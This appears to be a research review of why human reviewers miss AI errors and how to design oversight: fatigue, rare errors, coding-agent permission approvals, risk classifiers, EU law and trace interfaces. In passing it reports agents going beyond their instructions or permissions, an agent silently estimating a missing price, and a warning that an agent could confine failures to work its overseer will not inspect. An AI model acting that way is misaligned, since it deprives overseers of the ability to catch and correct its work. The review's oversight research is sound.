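Deadlines reduce sensitivity even when people judge alone, as expected if this is their main effect. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people searched X-ray images, sometimes with an automated aid. High time pressure lowered their accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%. They missed more targets (by 9.4 percentage points) and raised more false alarms (by 4.0 points), which indicates lower sensitivity. Because misses rose more than false alarms, people may also have shifted somewhat towards answering "nothing there".

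The evidence on the criterion is more mixed than the students' results in the face-matching experiment described earlier. In another experiment, by Fysh and Bindemann, 60 people leaned towards "same person" when they had two or four seconds per pair, but not when they had six or eight. In *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, sensitivity again fell at the shortest times, but the deadline had no overall effect on the criterion. The criterion depended instead on whether the deadlines got tighter or looser during the session, so people's leanings may have changed with time spent on the task. Very short deadlines may therefore push people towards acceptance as well as reducing their sensitivity, but the loss of sensitivity is the more consistent finding.

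### Complacency when several tasks compete

Besides a deadline, the developer with nine patches has her own work to do. Research on aircraft cockpits and control rooms is more useful for understanding the effects of competing tasks than research on chatbots. In 2010, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research and argued that *complacency*, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, depends mostly on how people divide their attention.

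In their account, an operator has several tasks, one of which is automated. The others need her hands and eyes, while the automated one seems to run well without her, so she looks at it less. Because it rarely fails, she learns that she can look at it even less. When it does fail, she misses the failure because she was looking elsewhere or because she looked at the right display without taking it in. Practice alone does not prevent this, and experts are vulnerable too.

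In an experiment published by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993, participants in a simulated cockpit had to steer and manage fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They often missed the system's failures, especially when its reliability had stayed constant during the session. When monitoring the system was their only task, they detected its failures well.

Complacency fits the effort account, except that the effort account assumes the developer weighs each check against the chance of an error. In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, she has settled into a habit of looking elsewhere, so she doesn't see the evidence that would change it. If the coding tool got worse after an update, a developer who knew this would check more, as predicted in the table, but a complacent developer would not find out because she no longer opens the patches that contain the errors.

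Rosbach and colleagues note that people accept wrong automated advice even when they have only one task, which suggests that the difficulty of checking matters as well. A low detection rate alone cannot show whether operators have become less able to tell wrong answers from right ones or more reluctant to object.

### Which predictions hold

The prediction about rewards has the best support. People reject more wrong AI answers when they are rewarded for accuracy, if they can check the answers. This favours the effort account, although a Spinozan can say that rewards motivate people to correct what they first believed. The Spinozan model makes a distinctive prediction only when people are overloaded, and the reward experiments did not overload anyone.

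The evidence fits the guessing account less well than expected when people can decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong. In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could consult it. In another, where the advice appeared unprompted, refusals fell from 35% to 1%.

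If people accepted AI answers only because they had to say something, they should have used the "I don't know" option. They also reported much more confidence with AI than without it (an average of 76 against 30 in the experiment that asked), so they do not seem to have thought they were guessing. But they had no reason to expect the AI system to be wrong, and relying on a source one thinks is good differs from guessing blindly. The account may still hold for claims that a person has read and half forgotten. The experiments did not put anyone under load, and they cannot separate sensitivity from criterion because nearly all of the advice was wrong by design.

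The prediction about reliability has barely been tested on overloaded people judging AI claims. Nadarevic and Bell showed that people's guesses follow the share of claims that are true, but their participants were not distracted. Shaw and Nave gave participants feedback that revealed how often the chatbot was wrong, but they combined it with money.

The largest gap in the evidence is the effect of load itself. The experiments on AI answers mostly used deadlines, which leave a person's whole attention free until time runs out. *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (Cao, 2026), a trial registered in August 2026, will add some evidence. It aims to recruit about 600 people in China and the United States, who will each complete eight reasoning tasks with AI recommendations. The tasks vary in difficulty, and some of the recommendations are wrong. The trial is due to end in February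 2027, and its registry entry contains no results.

Cao varies both task difficulty and whether the advice is correct, so the results could show whether hard tasks reduce accuracy only when the advice is wrong, as would happen if people became more likely to accept it, or also when it is right. But a hard task makes the claim itself harder to check, whereas a second task takes away some of the attention needed to check it. Also, the main outcome is whether people answer correctly, so someone who ignores wrong advice and makes their own mistake may look the same as someone who follows it.

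### An experiment that could decide the rest

A better experiment would control the timing of the load, as Gilbert did, but leave reviewers to check claims themselves. Programmers would review short patches, each with a note from an AI tool, and could run a test that shows whether the note is true. One group would have no second task. Another would have to remember a string of digits while deciding whether to run the test, and a third would have to do so only right after a test had shown them the result. The software would record who ran the test. Later, everyone would write code that depends on what the patches do, which would reveal what they believed regardless of what they had clicked during the review.

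The three explanations predict different results in this experiment. On the effort account, digits before the test should make people run fewer tests, while digits afterwards should make little difference because people have already done the checking. On the Spinozan model, digits after the test should make people build on notes they have seen refuted, but should not cause comparable errors with notes that the test confirmed. On the guessing account, people distracted after the test should forget some refutations and some confirmations, and then rely on the tool's track record.

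To distinguish guessing from automatic belief, half the programmers should know they have a poor tool, and half should be able to answer "cannot tell". The poor tool would have to be right less than half the time, perhaps 30%. If it were right 60% of the time, a programmer who had forgotten a result would still do best to guess "true", and her guesses would look like automatic belief.

Such an experiment would also need many more wrong claims than Gilbert's had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed errors from 20% to 30%, researchers would need about 290 wrong claims in each condition, and more in practice, because one person's judgements resemble each other. If the good tool is right nine times in ten, as a reviewer might expect at work, that means about 2,900 reviews per condition. Shaw and Nave, and Haduong and Smith, avoided needing so many reviews by making the AI system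 wrong half the time, far more often than most reviewers would tolerate in a tool they use every day.

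## Fatigue, volume, and the case for giving people fewer claims to judge

Unlike in those experiments, people in many workplaces work long hours and judge hundreds of claims a day, few of them wrong. Workplaces also help separate two explanations of what fatigue does, because the quickest response to a computer's claim is to accept it in some jobs and to reject it in others. If tired people become more believing, they should accept more claims in both kinds of job. If they choose the quickest response, they should accept more claims in the first kind and reject more in the second.

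### Doctors who override and programmers who approve

When a doctor prescribes a drug on a computer, the software may warn that it interacts badly with something else the patient takes. These warnings usually come from fixed rules rather than AI, but the doctor, like a reviewer of AI claims, must decide whether to accept them. She can override a warning with a click or two, or look for another drug. In a 2006 review of the research, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

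A coding agent may ask for permission before it runs commands or changes files, and approving lets the work continue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which Anthropic published a few months later, gives a figure of 97%.

| | Quickest response | How often people give it |
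|---|---|---|
| Drug safety alert | Override it | 49–96% |
| Claude Code's request to run a command | Approve it | 93–97% |
| Claude Code's plan for a task | Approve it | 61% |

Clinicians mostly reject alerts and programmers mostly accept a coding agent's commands, so a general readiness to believe computers cannot explain both. Saving effort can, since both groups choose the response that gets them back to work. But the quickest response is also usually the right one. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite research in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid, and a survey in which computer security teams said 83% of their alerts were false. Most of a coding agent's commands are harmless. Someone who never tired and guessed from experience would reject alerts and accept commands at much the same rates, so those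 rates fit the guessing account as well.

They count less clearly against the Spinozan model. A doctor who dismisses a warning unread has not understood it, so the model does not imply that she believed it, even for an instant.

The figure for plans shows that the same users can be choosy. However, people may reject a plan because they have thought of something better, and a plan is easier to judge than a command. Most products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), and people without technical training typically can't tell what it will do. Even a programmer may learn little from it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains.

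Many users turn off permission requests altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. This is the best evidence here for the effort account, because a person who clicks "don't ask again" never reads the later commands and so cannot have come to believe them by reading them.

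A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not show that anyone was careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request on the screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

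If the testers early on rejected 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which ordinary users reject requests, then in signal detection terms their d′ was 0.93 and their c was 1.42. If they had later lost all ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones but kept the same criterion, they would still have rejected about 8% of both. The fall to 5% therefore suggests that they had become readier to approve, or that they were reading fewer requests. Anthropic does not report how often they rejected harmless commands late in a session, which we would need to know to choose between these explanations. That rate should fall to about 0.5% if only the criterion moved, and to about 0.9% if they read fewer requests with the same care.

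It is also unclear whether the testers were tired. After 50 harmless requests, a person has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a bad command would harm them less than it would on their own projects. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that they had grown less careful over time, that they clicked through familiar prompts, and that they sometimes skipped the review because they were in a hurry.

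### Depleted willpower, hungry judges and mammograms

For years, the theory of *ego depletion* gave psychologists an explanation for why tired people might stop doubting. According to this theory, self-control draws on a limited resource, so effort spent on one task leaves less for the next. If rejecting a claim requires self-control, as the Spinozan model suggests, a depleted reviewer should accept too many claims.

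Large replications have found little support for the theory. Martin Hagger and colleagues (2016) coordinated 23 laboratories, which tested about 2,100 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues (2021) ran another replication with 36 laboratories and about 3,500 people, and found an effect of 0.06. These results remove one reason for thinking that earlier effort uses up a developer's capacity to doubt. But the tiring tasks lasted minutes, so the results do not show that she can review patches for eight hours without harm.

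The best-known field study of tired judgement covered 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011). The share of requests granted fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at its end, then returned to about 65% after the judges had eaten. If fatigue caused the drop, this would be another case of tired people taking the easiest option, since rejecting a request leaves the prisoner where he is.

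Critics doubt that fatigue caused the drop in favourable rulings. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger's team replied that the pattern remained when they allowed for this. Andreas Glöckner (2016) then showed by simulation that sensible planning could produce much of the decline. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and unfavourable ones about five, so judges who leave cases that look long until after lunch will grant fewer requests just before lunch. Neither objection rules out an effect of hunger and fatigue, but the evidence does not support one nearly as large as a drop from 65% to zero.

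Breast screening provides much better data. In England, two experts separately examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They usually work through a batch in the same order, so both may be tired when they reach the same women. The trial protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, proposed having one expert read the batch in reverse, in the hope that the two would be fresh for different women and find more cancers. Changing the order had no effect in the trial, which covered more than a million women.

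*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the trial's records to follow 360 experts as they worked. The experts recalled 4.66% of women at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th woman since their last break. Their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. Their cancer detection rate did not reliably change, so the drop in recalls came mostly from fewer false alarms. The same decline appeared whether experts read a batch forwards or backwards, so it was not caused by suspicious mammograms coming first.

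Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that the experts became more reluctant to recall women (c rose) but no worse at recognising cancer (d′ stayed the same), and take this as evidence against enforced breaks.

The result on detection is less reassuring than "no change" suggests. In the model by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, every five further women multiply the odds of finding a cancer by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 women, that compounds to about 4% fewer cancers found, with an interval from 11% fewer to 2% more. They describe a Norwegian study of 610,104 women as partly contrary to theirs, but its estimate is nearly the same, at 5% fewer over the first 100 cases. The experts in Norway also made about 50 fewer false recalls for every cancer they no longer found, which is roughly what a shift in criterion would produce when nearly everyone is healthy.

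It is also unclear whether fatigue caused the shift. An earlier study of seven readers at one centre, *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), found that recalls were already less common in the second ten cases after a break than in the first ten. Few people tire within ten mammograms, so readers may instead start out overcautious and settle down as they see one normal image after another.

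These experts differ from the developer in ways that probably help them. They choose their own pace and breaks, read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and have no other task while reading, whereas her reviews interrupt other work. But if long stretches of approving raise her criterion for flagging a problem, a break may partly reset it, as it did for the experts. After the reset, the experts also called back more healthy women for tests. A company that worries more about bad patches than about delays might want its reviewers to become more cautious in the same way.

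### Why people miss rare errors

In the study of mammograms, only about 1% of women had cancer. Even people who aren't tired miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), people searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

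Part of the reason is that objecting less often is a sensible response to rarity. Suppose a reviewer wants to make as many right decisions as possible and treats a missed error as no worse than a wrongful rejection. If a share p of claims is false, her best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the rested developer, whose d′ is 2.12, this gives:

| False claims | Best criterion | False claims caught | Errors missed per 1,000 claims |
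|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 86% | 72 |
| 10% | 1.04 | 51% | 49 |
| 1% | 2.17 | 13% | 9 |

She is equally good at telling errors from good work in every row. She misses a larger share of errors when they are rare because most of her suspicions would be false alarms. A more reliable AI system still leaves fewer errors in total, but she catches a smaller share of those it makes. She can counteract this by giving misses more weight. If she counts a missed error as twenty times worse than a wrongful rejection, her best criterion at a 1% error rate falls to about 0.75 and she catches 62% of the errors, though she also sends back more good work.

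People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues apply a model by Wolfe and others, in which a person examines one part of an image after another until she reaches a *quitting threshold*, the point at which she gives up and calls the image clear. Rarity lowers this threshold, and people also demand more evidence before they report a target. A developer may likewise stop reading after the second file of a patch if the last fifty patches were sound, and she will then miss a fault in the fifth file, however little evidence she would need to report it. The effort account also predicts shorter searches, since the value of a check (p × q × L) falls in proportion to p.

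### The argument that volume is the real problem

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents erodes the abilities it requires. An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than a person can read them. To judge a request, the supervisor has to remember what the agent is trying to do, what it has already done and what could go wrong, while pursuing her own goal. Over months, she also does less of the work herself and loses the skill she needs to spot mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation", in which operators become less prepared to handle a system's failures as the system does more of the work.

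Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train AI systems on people's responses. If a tired reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly, and a company treats her approvals as signs of good work, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will give later reviewers even less reason to slow down.

The strongest argument for giving reviewers fewer claims is that it holds whichever account of acceptance is right. A reviewer with fewer claims has more attention left for rejecting what she has read, has to guess less often, and gives up less of her own work when she makes a check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) observes that large organisations were already short of reviewers before agents arrived. If the number of patches triples and the number of reviewers does not, better habits can make up only part of the difference.

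The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green reached a similar conclusion about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. Green found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. Second, because the policies assume that people can, they give agencies a false sense of security about faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors escape blame when one does harm. The blame may fall on frontline staff instead. Green has also said that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" because they have many cases to review (quoted by Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

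Green's remedy goes well beyond giving reviewers fewer claims to judge. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would review that case before the agency could go ahead. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency from the human reviewer, who bears it when a policy merely requires human review.

Some evidence suggests that volume is only part of the problem. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. False details swayed even the undistracted students in the crime-report experiments, who had few claims to deal with. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates ten-task sessions with an AI agent and assumes that each request makes the user more likely to approve the next one. The best policy for when to ask depended on how quickly the simulated users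 tired, and asking less often helped only if the remaining requests were the ones that mattered.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while it is still working. They also expect systems to change faster than people can adjust. They support calls for better explanations and logs, but argue that these do not help someone who is too tired to read them.

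### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The companies must also enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely too much on a system's output, which the law calls automation bias. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system.

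A developer can know all about automation bias and still have 300 outputs to review by five o'clock. Article 14 sets no limit on how many outputs one person may oversee and no minimum time for each. A regulator could still argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system at an impossible pace, especially since the law requires oversight measures that suit the risks and the context of use. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, the law also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though police, migration and border authorities can be exempt. This gives each match a second check but doubles the number of judgements people have to make.

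Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on suppliers' quality management. Article 14 will probably not help the developer even once it applies, because most tools for writing ordinary software are not on the high-risk list.

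### Sixty outputs out of three hundred

Suppose she has 480 minutes for 300 outputs. If she reads them all, she has 96 seconds for each and catches 30% of the errors. If she picks 60 and spends eight minutes on each, she catches 80% of the errors in those 60 and none of the others. Let s be the share of all errors that the chosen 60 contain. Selective review catches more errors when

0.80 × s > 0.30, or s > 0.375.

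The chosen fifth therefore has to contain more than 37.5% of all errors. If she picks the 60 outputs at random, they will contain about 20% of the errors and she will catch only 16% of all errors, roughly half as many as by skimming everything. Reading fewer outputs more carefully will catch fewer errors unless she has some idea where the errors are.

She doesn't need a very good idea of which outputs are wrong, though. If 15 of the 300 are wrong, a filter with a sensitivity of only about 0.56, compared with her own 2.12 when rested, would put 37.5% of the errors in the fifth of outputs it ranks as most suspect. With a filter that puts half of the errors there, she would catch six of the 15, compared with four or five if she skimmed everything. One in eight of her chosen outputs would be wrong, instead of one in twenty, which should make her less inclined to stop reading early.

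The share of errors in the chosen fifth, s, has to exceed the catch rate of a quick reading divided by that of a careful one. If skimming catches half of all errors, as it might with misspelled labels, the fifth must hold more than 62.5% of them. Long technical arguments are probably closer to the original example. If some errors do far more harm than others, the reviewer should consider the share of harm instead of the share of errors. A fifth that holds only 25% of the errors may still be the right choice if it contains every change to the login code.

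### How to choose, and what can go wrong

The obvious way to choose which claims people should judge is by risk. Mitchell and colleagues recommend written limits on what an agent may do without approval, automatic checks for anything that needs no judgement, and *batch review*, in which the agent finishes a unit of work before a person examines all of it. Some products let the user approve a plan instead of every step. This avoids many requests, but the user approves only what the agent says it will do. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked.

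Anthropic's auto mode is a large-scale example of selecting actions for review by risk. It lets routine actions through and sends the rest to an AI classifier, which blocks those that look dangerous. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to decide again. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier would have allowed.

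Anthropic sells the product, and the testers set a low standard for comparison. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the user as having consented. Anthropic writes that relying on the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully. It recommends that people review high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves.

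Any such filter leaves some claims that nobody reads. If it looks for dangerous commands, it will always pass over a harmless-looking command that corrupts a customer's records. People who skim everything also miss errors, but less consistently, so someone will eventually notice a fault that recurs every week. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer will not inspect could confine its failures to the uninspected work.

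The usual safeguard is a random audit. The developer could give six of her 60 places each day to outputs drawn at random from the unread pile. If the filter puts half of the errors in the chosen fifth, she would catch about 0.6 fewer errors a day there and about 0.15 more in the unread pile, for a total of about 5.55 instead of six. The audit would show her what the filter misses, but slowly. After 20 working days, she will have audited 120 outputs and found about three errors. With so few, the chosen fifth might hold anywhere from about 25% to 83% of all errors, so she still won't know whether its share exceeds the 37.5% threshold.

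Jarmak illustrates the same problem with a set of 1,000 items, of which 20 are defective. A random sample of 100 will contain about two of the defects, so a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Auditors can sample suspicious items more heavily and correct for this afterwards, but that works only for faults they already know to suspect. Several reviewers who pool their audits will learn faster than one. Planting errors also provides more data, but only about the reviewer's performance, not about the quality of the unread items.

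Conklin and colleagues propose choosing what to show a reviewer based on workload as well as risk. Their example is a sailor on a submarine who watches for cyberattacks on nearly a thousand connected devices while also helping to operate the weapons. The boat's instruments show how busy the crew is. More than 15 nearby vessels, an open torpedo tube or three manoeuvres within an hour would each count as high load. When load is high, the software would handle more alerts alone and show the sailor only the riskiest, perhaps with a single step highlighted. In quiet hours, the sailor would review more alerts in full, which would also keep their skills in practice.

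Nobody has tested the idea, and Conklin and colleagues present its central assumption, that conditions on board predict how well a person reviews, as a hypothesis. They warn that reviewers may start to approve what the system shows them without checking it, especially when busy, because they assume the system has dealt with the rest. An attacker who can raise the measured load could also use it to escape notice, so they exclude signals that an attacker might influence, such as how fast the display changes. They would log every alert that the sailor never saw and require the sailor to review a random sample.

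The hardest problem is that people are often busiest when a missed error would do the most damage. Conklin and colleagues therefore estimate the boat's exposure to attack separately from the crew's load, and let more alerts through when exposure is high. The developer faces the same problem the night before a release, when everyone wants approvals and a bad patch would reach every customer by morning. A tool that measured only her load would hide the most patches from her that night. Her company can leave the unread patches out of the release, an option that a submarine crew often lacks.

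## Interfaces that make a false claim easier to reject

Even if a filter leaves the developer with only 60 outputs a day, she has to judge each one from what the tool shows her, which is often a confident summary, a long log and a large approve button. On one view of oversight, designers should make it easier for her to disbelieve a claim. Under the checking rule, a better screen would shorten a check, make it more likely to find an error or reduce the work that follows a rejection. General warnings to be sceptical may only lead her to reject more patches, sound and bad alike, whereas good evidence could help her tell them apart.

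### Explanations that let people check an answer

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that explanations help only when people can use them to verify an AI system's answer. Such an explanation need not describe how the system reached that answer.

Suppose an AI system says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. The reader can check the claim by reading that sentence alone. Now suppose the system says that a film review is favourable and highlights "the special effects wowed me". The critic did write those words, but the reader has to finish the review to learn that the critic thought the film was terrible.

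A person who can check answers can benefit even from a poor AI system. Suppose she classifies 80% of pictures correctly on her own and the system classifies 10% correctly. If she can always tell when the system is right, and otherwise relies on her own judgement, she gets 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% right.

Some evidence can settle a question one way but not the other. If a highlighted path through a maze crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but another path may exist. A failed test can show a developer that a patch is broken, but a pass does not show that the untested parts of the patch work.

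Fok and Weld tabulate 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation let people check the answer, people working with the AI system did better than people or the system did alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the answer and a confidence score. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published, which may have made them more likely to count an explanation as checkable if it had helped people.

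Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions each, with answers from a fictional language model that was right half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the acceptance rates.

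| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Sensitivity (d′) starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations mainly raised the criterion (c), so people accepted more right and wrong answers. Sources raised sensitivity by about half a standard deviation and barely changed the criterion. Fok and Weld's theory predicts this difference, since a link leads to independent evidence, while an explanation is more text from the same model. But people with sources still accepted 68% of the wrong answers.

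People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%). One contradictory explanation stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so those questions may have differed in other ways too.

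### Evidence beside the claim

An AI agent's evidence is usually scattered through its *trace*, the record of what it did. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 traces of agents working on websites. The traces averaged about 12 steps, and a person needed only three of them to check the answer. The rest were mostly scrolling, failed attempts and dead ends.

The tool HANSEL picks out the pages that an agent relied on and reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters in place, which an ordinary link might not do. If an agent looked for flats in the wrong city, the user sees that city in the search box and can correct it there. In a study with 14 people, HANSEL reduced time and effort on the tasks that people completed correctly, but this does not show that they caught more errors. The tool also missed about 14% of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence, and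 a user might not notice a missing page.

*AgentGUI* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its eight participants found information in traces faster with a new interface, but the study didn't test whether they rejected bad work.

An interface can also show the evidence before the claim. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied a chatbot that answers questions about food from a database of facts extracted from scientific papers. It first observed five students using an ordinary chat window beside tables of the retrieved facts, with some errors planted. The students tended to read the answer and then look for rows that matched it. One relied on the table because "that's all we have to believe".

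The researchers then built VArify, which first shows a summary of the retrieved facts and a graph linking foods, chemicals and diseases. The answer appears only after the user ticks a box confirming that she has reviewed them. She can trace a link in the graph to its source sentence, correct a faulty search and ask for a new answer.

Six food-science researchers tried VArify on three questions. One got a thin answer about heart disease, saw that the system had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", and got more useful results by choosing the broader term. The same person doubted that blueberries contain curcumin, opened the source and found that experimenters had injected it. Another studied the graph before revealing the answer. But two people sometimes overlooked the box, and one of them found the order confusing.

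These cases show how people can use evidence to catch an error, but not how often they will. Lee and colleagues had no comparison group and did not count the errors that people caught or missed. They do not claim that VArify reduces overreliance. The person who caught the curcumin error knew enough to be suspicious. If the system fails to retrieve a fact and the user has never heard of it, nothing on the screen will show her that it is missing.

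### Three studies of agent traces

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that browses websites, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could view its steps, summaries and screenshots. Of the 31 attempts that did not hit technical problems or run out of time, 16 ended with a wrong result. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Many found the trace long and repetitive.

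The second study compared three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with phrases linked to screenshots, and a list of the requirements a right answer had to meet, followed by the agent's assumptions. Participants judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each display.

| | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
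| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Linked text | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. The participants' comments suggest another reason the flowchart did poorly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart can show a sensible plan even when the agent carried out a step badly.

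For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Clicking a requirement showed the relevant step and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

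| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the published percentages and averages. The new display did not help people catch more errors. Its small advantage in accuracy came from two fewer wrongful rejections. People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with it, but with so few participants this could be chance. They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, and the statistical evidence for that difference is only slightly stronger.

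The ticks may help explain the misplaced confidence. The researchers added them by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. Such a tick looks like an independent check but only repeats the agent's claim. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the tasks themselves, which may have made their accuracy similar with both displays.

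### Smaller claims, stated doubts and rival answers

Splitting output into parts has some support from psychology, since the bias in the crime-report experiments was much weaker when each statement appeared separately with its own label. The evidence from AI output is less direct. The list of requirements did best in the second trace study, but it also included assumptions, so its advantage may not have come from splitting.

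*Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes an experiment in which students decided separately on each of eight AI writing suggestions, four of them flawed. Another group could accept or reject all eight at once, as many commercial tools allow. But the researchers did not analyse which suggestions that group chose, so the experiment cannot show whether separate decisions help people catch more flaws.

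Splitting helps only if the reader can check the parts. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from companies' emissions reports. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of a table, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. In the third trace study, people often checked the arithmetic or compared the text with a screenshot and missed an error elsewhere.

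Designers can also mark the uncertain parts of an answer. According to Kim and colleagues, some ways of doing this have helped in experiments with language models and others have not. Lee and colleagues decided against a single certainty score because the numbers available to them measured different things. For instance, matching "heart disease" to "pulmonary heart disease" could score well for similar wording and still be wrong.

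When an agent states a specific doubt, the reader knows what to check. If the agent had noted that it guessed the child's ticket price, the family would have known where to look. Two participants in the second trace study used the listed assumptions to find errors, and another preferred that display because it showed what the agent had been unable to find. A short list can also mislead. Two people in the third study worried that a list with few or no assumptions had left some out.

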